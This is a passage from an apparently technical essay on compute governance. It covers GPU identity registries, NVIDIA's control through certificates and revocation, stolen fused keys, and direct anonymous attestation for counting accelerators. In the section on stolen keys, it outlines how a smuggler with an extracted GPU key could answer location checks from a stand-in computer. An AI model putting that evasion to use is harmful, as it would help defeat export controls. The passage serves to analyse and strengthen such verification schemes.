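NVIDIA sells the GPUs, certifies their identities, runs the revocation service and now wants to check the locations of some customers' GPUs. It could in principle revoke the certificate of a GPU whose owner broke NVIDIA's rules, and customers who require attestation would then refuse that GPU. A resale might also depend on NVIDIA's approval if buyers came to expect a good result from its location service.

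NVIDIA already has power over its customers without using the chips' identities. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that neoclouds must name their customers before they receive GPUs, and that NVIDIA can reclaim GPUs if a data centre is late. This power comes from the GPU shortage. Power over a certificate could last longer, because it continues after the sale and affects second-hand buyers who have no contract with NVIDIA.

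A registry could reduce this dependence the same way an owner who issues certificates does. It would check NVIDIA's certificate once, when a GPU enters the registry, and then keep its own record of the GPU's public key. If NVIDIA later revoked the certificate, the registry could consider the reason before deciding whether to remove the GPU. Manufacturers would still decide which new chips could enter, but they would have less control over resale.

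### Stolen keys

A permanent key helps a registry identify a device, but its theft is hard to repair because the key can't be changed. Someone who extracted the fused key from a GPU could smuggle the GPU to a banned country and use the key on a small computer in Singapore to answer the location checks. If the smuggler kept the GPU off the network, the registry would never receive responses from two devices with the same identity.

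The attack would be hard if the smuggler had to open and study each chip, which might damage it, but easy if the keys leaked from the factory or a software flaw exposed them in every GPU of one model. Persistent identity is therefore good evidence when the adversary is an ordinary smuggler, but weaker when it is a government with a well-equipped laboratory. Random physical inspections would help, because an inspector who asked to see a particular GPU would find only the small computer.

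For Caliptra chips, the registry could also record the LDevID key after the owner burns new field entropy, to protect against an earlier theft of the device secret. The bank would probably change the LDevID after a purchase, so the registry would have to recheck the permanent identity and record the new key.

### Could DAA prove that a chip is registered without naming it?

A registry could act as the issuer for direct anonymous attestation (DAA) and admit each accelerator after checking its permanent identity. A tenant renting an accelerator from the hosting company could then verify that it was registered but couldn't recognise it later.

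With Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), the registry, unlike a privacy CA, couldn't identify the accelerator even if the tenant shared its records. But accelerator makers would have to add support for DAA.

Counting accelerators is harder, because one device can sign for another if signatures are unlinkable. Suppose an inspector finds 1,200 accelerators in a data centre, but only 1,000 are registered. If 200 of the registered accelerators sign twice, all 1,200 checks succeed. The inspector can detect this by using the same basename (the string that determines a device's pseudonym) for the whole inspection. Each registered accelerator then has one pseudonym, so the 1,200 signatures contain only 1,000 different pseudonyms.

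The choice of basename decides how much privacy is left:

| Basename | What the verifier can count | What the verifier can link |
|---|---|---|
| New for every check | Nothing reliable | Nothing |
| One for each site and month | Registered chips at that site | A chip's answers at that site in that month |
| One for all sites each month | Registered chips overall, without counting any twice | A chip's moves between sites in that month |

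If each site has its own basename, a company could move the same accelerators between data centres and have them counted at both. A shared basename would expose this but would also reveal legitimate moves. Either way, the inspector learns the number of chips, so DAA can't hide the size of a fleet from the inspector. The registry must also give each accelerator only one credential at a time, because an accelerator with two could have two pseudonyms.

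Revocation also takes more computation, because every honest accelerator would need a separate proof for each entry on a list of signatures from missing chips. With 450,000 entries and one millisecond per proof, a single attestation would take seven and a half minutes.

Credentials that expire each month are more practical. A million accelerators would need about one renewal every 2.6 seconds, which an ordinary server could handle. But each accelerator would have to identify itself to the registry every month, so the registry's operator would know which ones were still in use. With a shorter period, stolen accelerators would lose their credentials sooner, but the operator would get more frequent information about which accelerators were in use.

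DAA is a poor fit for export enforcement. Feldgoise sees location checks mainly as a way to generate leads, and to follow a lead, an investigator needs to know which chip is missing and who bought it. An anonymous check would show only that, say, 200 chips had failed to respond, without identifying them.

DAA could work better for tenants, or for inspectors from another country who need to confirm a total but have no right to track individual chips. Even for them, a privacy CA that certifies a new AK for each lease or inspection would be easier to build, because accelerators can already sign with ordinary keys. DAA is worth the extra work mainly where owners fear that the registry and the verifiers will share their records.
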